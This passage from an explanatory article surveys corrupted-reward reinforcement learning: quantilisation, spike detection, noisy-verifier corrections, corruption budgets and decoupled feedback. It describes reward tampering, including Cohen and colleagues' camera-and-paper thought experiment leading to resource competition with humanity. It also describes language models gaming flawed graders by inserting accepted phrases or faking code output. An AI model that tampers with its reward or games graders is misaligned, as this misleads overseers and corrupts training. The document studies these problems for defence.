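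More experience doesn't help, because the agent can observe a room's reward only from inside that room, and no other observation contradicts a corrupt reading. Decoupled feedback would let the agent check its readings by learning the reward of one state while in another.

Despite this result, if the CR agent's initial probabilities accurately describe how sensors fail, no policy that sees the same observations can earn more true reward than the CR agent on average over the worlds they describe. The regret of 0.9 arises in a world that the agent may have had good reason to think unlikely. The proof also requires the agent to prefer a single state after exploring, though nearly all choices of initial probabilities satisfy this. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds wherever the faults are, which matters when faults tend to occur exactly where the agent will look for reward, as they did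 in the shower and the lagoon.

### Quantilisation

An agent that always settles where it observes the same kind of reward is vulnerable if that reward is corrupt. *Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the choice of state partly random. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

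Their bound on the regret follows in a few steps. Take the case where no state is known to be safe. In an easy environment, at least (1 − δ)|S| states have a true reward of δ or more, so the agent has at least that many to pick from. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0. The agent therefore picks a state with a correct reading with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|), and that state is worth at least δ. Its expected true reward per step is at least

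δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

Faults can also remove good states from the pool by lowering their readings. But each fault used this way leaves one fewer to make a bad state look good, and the bound still holds.

A higher δ means better states but a smaller pool, in which each corrupt state is more likely to be picked. To find the best compromise, write x for the corrupt share q/|S| and y for 1 − δ. The expression becomes

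(1 − y)(1 − x/y) = 1 + x − (y + x/y)

The term y + x/y is smallest at y = √x, where it equals 2√x. The expected reward is then at least 1 + x − 2√x = (1 − √x)². Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

with δ = 1 − √(q/|S|).

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, √0.001 is about 0.032 and the regret bound is 1 − 0.968² ≈ 0.06. In a world of 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, this means picking from a pool of at least about 32 states, each with an observed reward of 0.968 or more. The RL and CR agents could have regret close to 1 in such a world.

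The bound weakens quickly as faults become more common, from 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt to 0.53 when 10% are. Lasting damage is a particular problem. Suppose the robot can break its sensor, which then gives wrong readings in every room until someone repairs it. The model now has two copies of each room, one with a working sensor and one with a broken one, so half of all states are corrupt and the bound is 0.91.

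The bound is also an average over the agent's random choice of state. In the example with 1,000 states, up to about 3% of agents would pick the corrupt state and stay there permanently.

Acting at random improves the agent's guarantee. Everitt and colleagues compare this to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. With shuffling, no particular list is reliably slow to sort. Randomness would not help the agent if the faults were also scattered at random.

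### Why ordinary randomness does not help

Many standard algorithms already act partly at random, mainly to explore. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally takes a random one. A *softmax* agent can take any action but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values.

Everitt and colleagues show with a small example that neither algorithm has a comparable guarantee. One of two states has a correct reading just below 1, and the other reads 1 but is worth 0. Only one action leads to the good state, and the rest lead to the corrupt one. With 100 actions, choosing completely at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, and both algorithms favour that state further because its reading is higher. Their regret is therefore close to 1 at any level of randomness. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states rather than among the actions,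 so it has an even chance of reaching the good state and a regret of about ½.

The simulations in the same paper use a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, took a random action 10% of the time. The last row, calculated for comparison, gives the average if the agent picked evenly among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

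| Average true reward | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even pick among high tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three grids and spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards but far higher true rewards when there were several goals. Their results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks one tile and stays on it.

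With two or four goals, the quantilising agents did roughly as well as a uniformly random pick would predict. With one goal, all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so by the agent's definition they should select the same two tiles and give the same average true reward of 0.45. But the true reward fell to 0.049 at δ = 0.8, so nearly every run ended on the corrupt tile. The simulated agent must have differed from the definition in some way that mattered in this grid. The regret bound also does not apply to these grids, because most of their tiles are worth only 0.1 and so they are not easy environments.

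### Quantilising when the agent cannot stay put

In most tasks an agent has to keep moving to earn reward, so it needs to pick a policy instead of a state. Picking at random among all high-scoring policies would fail for the same reason ε-greedy does. If many routes pass through one corrupt state, most high-scoring policies may get their reward from that state.

Everitt and colleagues' general version avoids this by looking at where each policy's reward comes from. A state contributes its observed reward multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there. A set of n states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/n. The agent finds non-overlapping supporting sets that cover as many states as possible, picks a state at random from their union, and follows the policy supported by that state's set. A policy that earns its reward in many states is more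 likely to be picked than one that earns it all in a single state, where one corrupted reward could account for all of it.

If the sets together contain N states, the regret per step is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/N). Suppose a policy moves evenly round a loop of four states, two with a reward of 1 and two with none. Each rewarding state contributes ¼, so δ can be at most ½, and the bound for a pool of such policies cannot fall below ½ even if no state is corrupt. When an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, δ must be close to 0 and the bound is close to 1.

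Everitt and colleagues intend this version for theory only. The agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy and then solve a hard search problem to choose the sets. The designer also has to set δ in advance, and the best choice depends on how many states are corrupt, which is usually unknown.

They speculate that in the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20% more than finishing, a quantilising agent might have to give up only about 20% of its observed reward to pick from a large range of winning policies. This works only if the threshold is low enough to include the winning policies and those policies outnumber the ways of exploiting the loop.

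### Finding corrupt states by their spikes

Quantilisation is meant for an agent that cannot tell which reward readings are wrong. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) describes a class of CRMDPs in which the agent can identify the corrupt readings. In this class, the true reward changes gradually between similar states and corrupt readings stand out.

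The designer supplies a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance. If two *observed* rewards differ by more, the pair is a violation, and at least one of the rewards is wrong. The last condition is that each corrupt state has more violations with correct states alone than any correct state has with all states. Mancuso and colleagues also allow a measure that adds up the sizes of the violations instead of counting them.

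In an example with five rooms in a row, each a distance of 1 from the next, the readings are 6, 7, 11, 9 and 10, but the third room is really worth 8. Its reading is too far from those of the first, second and fourth rooms, so it has three violations, while no other room has more than one. The detection algorithm checks the rooms in order from most violations to fewest. It marks a room as corrupt if it still has violations against the unmarked rooms, and stops at the first room that has none. Here it marks only the third room, since the other four readings are consistent. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states whenever the conditions hold.

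The correct readings also limit what a corrupt state can be worth. The second room is worth 7, so the third is worth at most 8, and the fourth is worth 9, so the third is worth at least 8. Here the agent recovers the true reward exactly, but in general it gets a range. Mancuso and colleagues train the agent on the lowest value in the range. They prove that this leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward, with no regret, if at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state.

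Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two grids of 25 tiles with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Tiles closer to a goal in one corner gave more reward, but tiles in two other corners showed a reward of 11 instead of the true 6. When trained on the observed reward, the agent went straight to one of those corners and collected 73 points of observed reward but only 48 of true reward. With detection, it learned the optimal policy and collected a true reward of 64. This took about 57,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 for an agent that saw the true reward. The second grid had corrupt tiles on the way to the goal, so the guarantee no longer applied. The agent still reached 64, with about twice as much data as the agent that saw the true reward.

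This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the assumptions exclude the mirror worlds. In the mirror image of the five rooms, each room is worth 16 minus its original reward, so every reading is wrong. But a spiky CRMDP must have at least one correct state, so the assumptions rule this world out.

The method depends heavily on the distance function, and Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge that future research should find ways to learn it. To choose it, a designer has to know in advance how quickly the true reward can change. A robot near the top of a staircase may be one step from a disaster, so a distance function that treats its position and the next one as similar would be wrong. Faults that affect a whole region are also a problem. If the readings for every room on one floor are 5 points too high, they are consistent with each other, and violations appear only in comparisons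 with rooms on other floors. The correct rooms may then have as many violations as the corrupt ones.

### Agents that cannot tell the goal from its signal

The theorems so far concern agents that cannot find out which readings are wrong. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues, more pessimistically, that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would probably conclude that the signal itself is the goal, and would act to control it.

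In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses a thought experiment about a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. He explains that the box removes the problem of measuring what people want. The number still has to reach the agent, so a camera points at the box and software turns the image into a reward.

All of the agent's rewards so far fit two explanations. The reward may match the number on the box, or it may match the number that the camera sees. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and his co-authors describe how the agent could test these explanations by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the sheet and not the box, which would leave only the second explanation. From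 then on, the agent would try to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. More energy could always make the camera a little safer from accidents and from people, so the agent would end up competing with humanity for resources.

In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would cause everyone to die. Informally, they are:

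1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its rewards, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box over the camera.
4. The experiment risks little reward.
5. An agent can in principle gain enough power to secure its reward.
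6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat humans in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to tampering, and the last two make it catastrophic. A critic could therefore accept that advanced agents would tamper with their rewards and still doubt that they could overpower everyone who tried to stop them.

One reply, which applies Turner's claim about reward to the first assumption, is that an agent might understand where its rewards come from and still not want them. For example, a monk can predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and decline it because taking it would change what he cares about. Defenders of the argument can answer that it applies to any agent that deliberately pursues reward, for whatever reason, but this narrows the claim to those agents.

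A related objection is that an agent can be good at a task without maximising its reward. A video game player who refuses to cheat will play better, in the ordinary sense, than one who hacks the scoreboard. But if designers select agents only by their recorded scores, they will favour the hacker whenever the hack goes unnoticed.

The CRMDP helps most in examining the third assumption. The test with the sheet of paper shows that the observed reward follows the camera. It shows that the goal does too only if the agent takes its goal to be whatever best predicts the rewards it receives, which the CR agent does not do. If its initial beliefs include a true reward that depends on the box and a corruption function that depends on the camera, it will regard the sheet as a fault and have no reason to leave it there. Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation can refute the other interpretation,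 so the designer has to build in the distinction between true reward and corruption. Even then, the agent may not know which of its other readings are corrupt, and it can have the same regret as before.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways to avoid the problem and their biggest concerns about each. A *myopic* agent plans only a short way ahead, so it gains little from tampering that takes a long time to increase its reward. An agent trained by imitation copies what people do, and a risk-averse agent avoids gambles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from people's behaviour. They also consider quantilisation, which depends on how many ways there are to tamper. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such ways may be comparatively rare, because overriding a sensor may take a deliberate sequence of actions. That is plausible for a robot that would have to stumble on the right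 sequence, but less so for an agent that can place a sheet of paper in front of a camera in thousands of ways. If most policies with a reward near 1 involve a sheet of paper, an agent that picks among them at random will probably tamper.

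## Random noise, limited adversaries and corruption the agent causes

Researchers use "corrupted reward" for three different problems, and a method that solves one can be useless for another. In the mildest, errors occur at random and at fixed rates, whatever the agent does. In the second, an adversary can falsify only a limited number of rewards. In the third, the corrupt reward MDP, errors are tied to particular states, so the agent's behaviour determines how often they occur.

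### Random errors and the confusion matrix

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes random errors with a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. The same table applies in every state.

These errors need not average out to zero. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the sensor's only fault is that it reads a true reward of 0 as 1 in 60% of cases. An action with a true reward of 0 then has an average reading of 0.6 and looks better than an action worth 0.5. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024), which extends the matrix to continuous rewards, also covers errors that change which policy looks best.

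An agent that knows the matrix can remove this bias by replacing each reading with a *surrogate reward*, chosen so that the surrogates average out to the true reward. In the example, readings of 0.5 and 1 keep their values and a reading of 0 counts as −1.5. The worthless action then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 0. In general, the agent finds the surrogates by multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the list of rewards, so they exist whenever the matrix has an inverse.

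Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the best policy, though it may need more data because the surrogates vary more than the true rewards. Their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det², where det is the determinant of the matrix. Here det is 0.4, so the factor is 6.25. On five Atari games, the method raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10%, and by 80.8% at 30%.

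This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the errors must follow one table. To learn this table, Wang and colleagues pool repeated readings of the same state and action to estimate the true reward, then work out the error rates from that estimate. Their procedure also assumes that the true reward is the same each time. It would fail in the house robot's shower, where the pooled estimate would be 1 and the sensor would appear to make no errors.

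### A grader as a noisy channel

Developers train many language models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic grader, called a verifier, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The verifier might compare a solution to a maths problem with an answer key, or run a program against a set of tests. It can reject correct answers, such as "1/2" when the answer key contains "0.5", and accept wrong ones, such as a faulty program that passes a short list of tests.

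Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the grader as a channel with two error rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, the false-negative rate. Let ṙ be the true reward and r̃ the observed one. The average observed reward is

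E[r̃ | ṙ] = (1 − ρ₁)ṙ + ρ₀(1 − ṙ) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)ṙ

Subtracting ρ₀ and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ leaves ṙ on the right-hand side. The corrected reward is therefore

(r̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

which equals the true reward on average, provided that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1. This is the surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues for the case of two possible rewards.

Cai and colleagues test it with ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, so the denominator is 0.7. An accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143. The averages come out as they should:

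- Correct answer: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
- Wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

The determinant is also 0.7, so the sample bound roughly doubles. If both error rates were 0.45, it would grow a hundredfold.

Even without the correction, correct answers average a reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so training pushes the model in the right direction. The correction only widens the gap from 0.7 to 1, and a popular training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), cancels even that. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts one answer out of four, that answer scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58, with or without the correction.

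Cai and colleagues point this out, so they use the corrected rewards in the update without normalising them by group. They also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only ρ₁. It weights accepted answers by ρ₁ and rejected ones by ρ₁ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so correct answers still score higher on average.

They tried the forward correction with a real rule-based grader, using a small language model to recheck some of the rejected answers. With the correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 33.7% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 31.6% for the grader alone and 30.1% for rechecking without the correction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The algebra largely supports this, although a larger reward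 signal also reduces the relative weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Wrong or changing error rates

Suppose a developer overestimates both rates, using 0.2 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.1 and 0.2. Accepted answers then get a reward of 1.6 and rejected ones −0.4. Correct answers still average more than wrong ones, 1.2 against −0.2, but individual rewards vary more, which makes each update less reliable. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they overestimated the rates but held up when they underestimated them. The forward correction, which involves no division, was much less sensitive to errors in the rates.

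Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how errors at fixed rates affect a whole training run. They define J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, and let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. In their simplified model of GRPO, this share changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the outcome. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise merely slows this down. At J = 0 the model drifts, and below 0 wrong answers take over. In experiments on writing Python code, with artificial grading errors, learning did turn into decline at about J = 0.

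Other experiments fit this theory less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% when they flipped none. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level (J = 0.4).

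The error rates may also change as the model's answers change. Rad and colleagues note that J then gives only the current direction of learning. Cai and colleagues try to track these changes by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a second grader and updating their estimate of ρ₁. However, they assume that nearly all accepted answers are correct, so this procedure would miss a rise in false positives.

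### An adversary with a budget

An adversary can choose which rewards to falsify, so no fixed error rate describes the result. Researchers instead limit the total damage with a *corruption budget*, C, a number unrelated to the corruption function C in a CRMDP. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), for example, the adversary picks at most C out of T rounds to corrupt before the learner acts. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses a stronger adversary, which decides what to corrupt after seeing the learner's current behaviour.

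An example shows why regret has to grow with C. One of two slot machines always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but for the first C rounds the adversary makes both display ½. During these rounds the learner sees the same thing whichever machine is good, so its regrets in the two cases add up to C. In at least one case, then, its regret is C/2 or more.

A robust learner need not lose much more than this. If C of n readings between 0 and 1 are false, they can shift the average by at most C/n. A learner that relies on this average for another n rounds therefore loses about C. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) uses a related argument, which bounds the time the learner needs to recover from each corruption and adds up the losses.

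In early results, the corruption budget multiplied the regret the learner would have had without corruption. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) compares a 2018 bound of this kind, by Lykouris and colleagues, with a 2019 bound that adds the budget as a separate term. For ten slot machines, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1 per round, and a budget of 100, the 2018 bound is 90,000 and the 2019 bound is 1,090, ignoring constants and logarithms.

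Lykouris and colleagues took up the problem for MDPs in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019). There an adversary can interfere with transitions as well as rewards. Wei, Dann and Zimmert later showed that a learner can keep its regret over K runs of the task, or *episodes*, to the order of

√K + C_L + C_P

where C_L is the budget for corrupting rewards and C_P the budget for corrupting transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), which reports this result, adds that Wu and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. If the budgets stay fixed, the regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

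### Flipped preference labels

People often give feedback by labelling the better of two examples of behaviour rather than by scoring each one. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that gets one label per episode, from a comparison with a fixed reference. An adversary can flip at most C labels over K episodes. The learner knows the transition probabilities but has to learn the reward, which is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights.

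The learner also cares about risk. Its goal is the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, its regret is at most

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where κ depends on how differences in reward translate into labels. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels and the second is the cost of the flipped ones.

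With 10,000 episodes, 100 flipped labels and α = 1 (the ordinary average), both terms equal 100 × d/κ. If the learner cares only about the worst tenth of outcomes (α = 0.1), the first term rises to about 316 × d/κ and the second to 1,000 × d/κ. Flipped labels therefore matter more to a more cautious learner.

Ni and Lai's algorithm weights each comparison by how uncertain the learner is about it, because a flipped label does the most harm where there are few others to offset it. Under four kinds of attack, the algorithm had lower regret than a robust version without the weights.

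Other methods allow for a fixed share of bad labels. *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies, a type of model that generates actions, and lets the policy disregard up to a share γ of the labels. The developer must estimate γ in advance. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that a share ε of a fixed dataset is corrupt. A fixed share is harder to handle than a fixed number, because the number of bad labels grows with the data. If an adversary flips 1% of all labels, C is 0.01K, and Ni and Lai's bound on the regret per episode no longer shrinks to zero.

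### Why a budget fails when the agent causes the errors

A single corrupt state can use up any corruption budget if the agent keeps visiting it. Suppose the house robot's shower has a true reward of 0.1 but an observed reward of 1, while the kitchen has a true reward of 0.6. If the robot spends a share f of its time in the shower, the total corruption C after T steps is 0.9fT. A robot that never leaves the shower has a total corruption of 0.9T and a regret of 0.5T. A regret bound of √T + C then holds but is uninformative, because it exceeds the robot's regret even when it stays in the shower forever.

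These totals get large in the grid simulations by Everitt and colleagues. In the grid with one goal tile, Q-learning accumulates a total corruption of about 911,000 and a regret of about 891,000 over a million steps, while √T is only 1,000.

A single corrupt tile caused all of this. Quantilisation depends on the number of corrupt *states*, which stays at one however often the agent visits it, while a corruption budget is measured in corrupt *readings*, which accumulate with every visit.

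Requiring the adversary to choose the corrupt rounds in advance, as in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, does not help either. Nobody knows beforehand when the robot will be in the shower, so the adversary would have to list every round. That paper's regret bound grows with √(TC), which equals T when C = T.

### Why the correction fails when the policy seeks out errors

The correction for random errors fails for a related reason. Suppose that at the start of training, 10% of wrong answers and no correct ones contain a certain phrase, and the grader accepts every answer that contains it. The grader rejects all other wrong answers and a random 20% of correct ones. The error rates are 0.1 and 0.2 as before, so the developer uses the same correction.

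A wrong answer with the phrase now gets 1.286 every time, while a correct answer without it averages 1. Training therefore favours the phrase, and as it spreads, the false-positive rate rises towards 1. If a developer keeps re-estimating the rates, the denominator reaches zero when ρ₀ reaches 0.8. Beyond that point the correction reverses and penalises every accepted answer, including correct ones. No formula based only on the grader's verdict can solve this, because the grader gives the same verdict to a correct answer and to a wrong one with the phrase.

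Cai and colleagues show that their correction leaves a bias if the features that mislead the grader also affect how likely the model is to write an answer, and they suggest combining the correction with a grader that is harder to fool. In a test where errors depended on the answer's format, accuracy was 31.9% with the correction and 17.6% without it. But only the false-negative rate varied with format. The false-positive rate was 20% for every format, so the model could not earn more reward for wrong answers by changing how it wrote them.

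In a harder test, Egashira and colleagues trained models to add decimal numbers, using a grader that was accurate except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with an accurate grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up the output.

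Rad and colleagues' theory would not predict this collapse. The planted flaw never causes the grader to reject a correct answer, so J is 1 − ρ₀ and cannot be negative. Their theory assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but here the model could choose the kind that the grader always accepted.

The initial error rate was also a poor guide to how training would turn out. In another experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range and accepted near misses on one side only. This grader made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to guess too high or too low. For the planted phrases, the outcome depended more on how often the model already used them and whether the answers containing them tended to be correct. Among phrases that went with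 wrong answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones usually died out.

False negatives did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. For false positives, Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a fully accurate grader at regular intervals. Using it every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse.

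These flaws were planted, and real ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with an ordinary but weak set of software tests. The share of faulty programs that passed did not grow in any of its three families of runs, and in one it tended to fall. But language models have learned to exploit other graders, so a developer cannot tell from an error rate alone which model of corruption applies.

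| | Random noise | Limited adversary | Agent-caused corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | A random process with fixed rates | An opponent who can falsify a limited amount | Faults in particular states or for particular kinds of answer |
| Influence of the policy | None | It may affect what the opponent falsifies, but not the limit | It determines how often the errors occur |
| What the agent can learn | The best policy, with more data, if the confusion matrix is known and has an inverse | A policy with regret per episode close to zero, if C grows more slowly than the number of episodes | No guarantee without further assumptions, such as few corrupt states, or more reliable feedback |

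## Learning the reward of one state from another

The agents in the ten rooms failed because they could observe each room's reward only from inside that room. Everitt and colleagues call a state *self-observing* if its reward can be observed only from that state, as is true of every state in ordinary reinforcement learning. The house robot therefore gets its only reading of the shower's reward in the shower, where its sensor fails.

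*Decoupled feedback* is feedback about a state other than the one the agent is in. For example, a person could tell the robot while it is in the kitchen, where its sensor is dry, that standing in the shower has a low true reward. The 2017 paper that introduced the CRMDP also gives conditions under which such feedback is enough for the agent to learn the true reward.

### Adding readings about other states

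A CRMDP with decoupled feedback is a tuple

⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, {R̂_s}⟩

The states, actions, rewards, transitions and true reward function Ṙ are the same as before, but the model replaces the single corruption function with an observed reward function R̂_s for each state s. R̂_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as observed from s, or a blank, written #, if the agent can't observe it there. At each step, the agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state s′ and R̂_s(s′). An observed reward is corrupt if it differs from Ṙ(s′). The standard CRMDP is the special case in which R̂_s(s′) is blank whenever s′ ≠ s.

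An *observation graph* shows where information about each state can come from. It has an arrow from s to s′ whenever R̂_s(s′) is not blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only arrow from each state points back to itself. If a robot can ask about the shower while in the kitchen, its graph also has an arrow from the kitchen to the shower.

Letting the agent read a state's reward from other states does not help if any reading can be corrupt. The readings about the shower could be wrong in the same way in every room, and the agent could not distinguish this from a world where they are all correct. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore still holds, and Everitt and colleagues again assume limited corruption. Every reading the agent gets in a safe state is correct or blank, and at most q of the other states are corrupt. A state now counts as corrupt if the agent can get a wrong reading while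 in it, whichever state the reading is about.

### Two rooms and at most one fault

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, here called rooms, each worth 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one room is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of rooms 1 and 2, in that order.

| | Readings in room 1 | Readings in room 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
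| Ordinary feedback | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the pair (0, 1) in both rooms. If the true rewards were anything else, both rooms would be corrupt, so only (0, 1) is possible. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt. The true rewards could still be (0, 1), (0, 0) if room 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if room 1 is corrupt.

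The agent with decoupled feedback was lucky that its readings agreed. If it had read (0, 1) in room 1 and (1, 1) in room 2, it would know that one room was corrupt but not which one, so room 1 could be worth either 0 or 1. Readings from two rooms can't guarantee an answer when one of the rooms may be corrupt.

### Why the agent needs more than 2q observations

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps if it can get from any state to any other and if, for every state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

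- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The agent knows which states are safe, so it can trust any reading it gets in a safe state. If it has no such reading, it takes a majority vote. Among 2q + 1 readings of the same reward, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other. With only 2q readings, the vote could tie, because q could be right and the other q could agree on the same wrong value.

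In the example with ten rooms, where at most two were corrupt, the agent could not tell whether the room with a reading of 1.0 was the best or the worst. If it could observe every room from every other, it would have at least eight correct readings of each room's reward. Observing each room from five different rooms would be enough to guarantee the right answer.

The agent can sometimes manage with fewer readings. Suppose q = 1 and two rooms give conflicting readings about the shower. If one of those rooms has already given a reading about the kitchen that two others contradict, the agent can identify that room as corrupt and trust the other. Everitt and colleagues mention that a similar theorem holds under slightly weaker conditions if the agent finds and excludes corrupt states in this way.

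The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has observed every state from every state where this is possible. The bound on the expected time is

4D|A|^(2D)|S|³

where D is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. For ten rooms that are all one step apart, with one action for each room, this gives 400,000 steps. The agent would actually need about 520 on average, since each step gives it one of 100 equally likely readings. In larger worlds the bound is astronomical, because it grows exponentially with D. It establishes that learning is possible, but not that it is practical.

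A second theorem concerns the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward but still had a regret of 0.9 per step in the ten rooms. Under the same conditions as before, its regret becomes *sublinear*, which means that the regret per step shrinks to zero over time.

To prove this, Everitt and colleagues compare the CR agent with a policy that explores until it has identified the true reward and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning how actions lead to states. This policy's total regret over t steps grows only slightly faster than √t. The CR agent minimises average regret over the worlds it considers possible, so its average must be at least as low. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in even one of those worlds, that loss would eventually push its average regret above the other policy's. The guarantee requires better data but no change to how the CR agent reasons.

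### Four sources of feedback

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to ordinary rewards and to three alternatives.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, places an agent and a human in the same environment. Both try to maximise the human's reward function, but only the human knows it, so the agent has to infer it from the human's actions. If the human chooses one action over another, the states that follow the chosen action are presumably at least as good as those that would have followed the other.

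Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison suggested that agents could learn values from stories, such as news reports, fairy tales, novels and films. In one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a human occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation.

| Source of feedback | Where the agent can observe a state's reward | Whether this meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
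| Human actions (CIRL) | Mainly in states a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories | Wherever it can hear a story about that state | Yes, if there are more than 2q such places |
| Careful evaluation | In a safe state, such as the laboratory | Yes, if the evaluator can judge every state from there |

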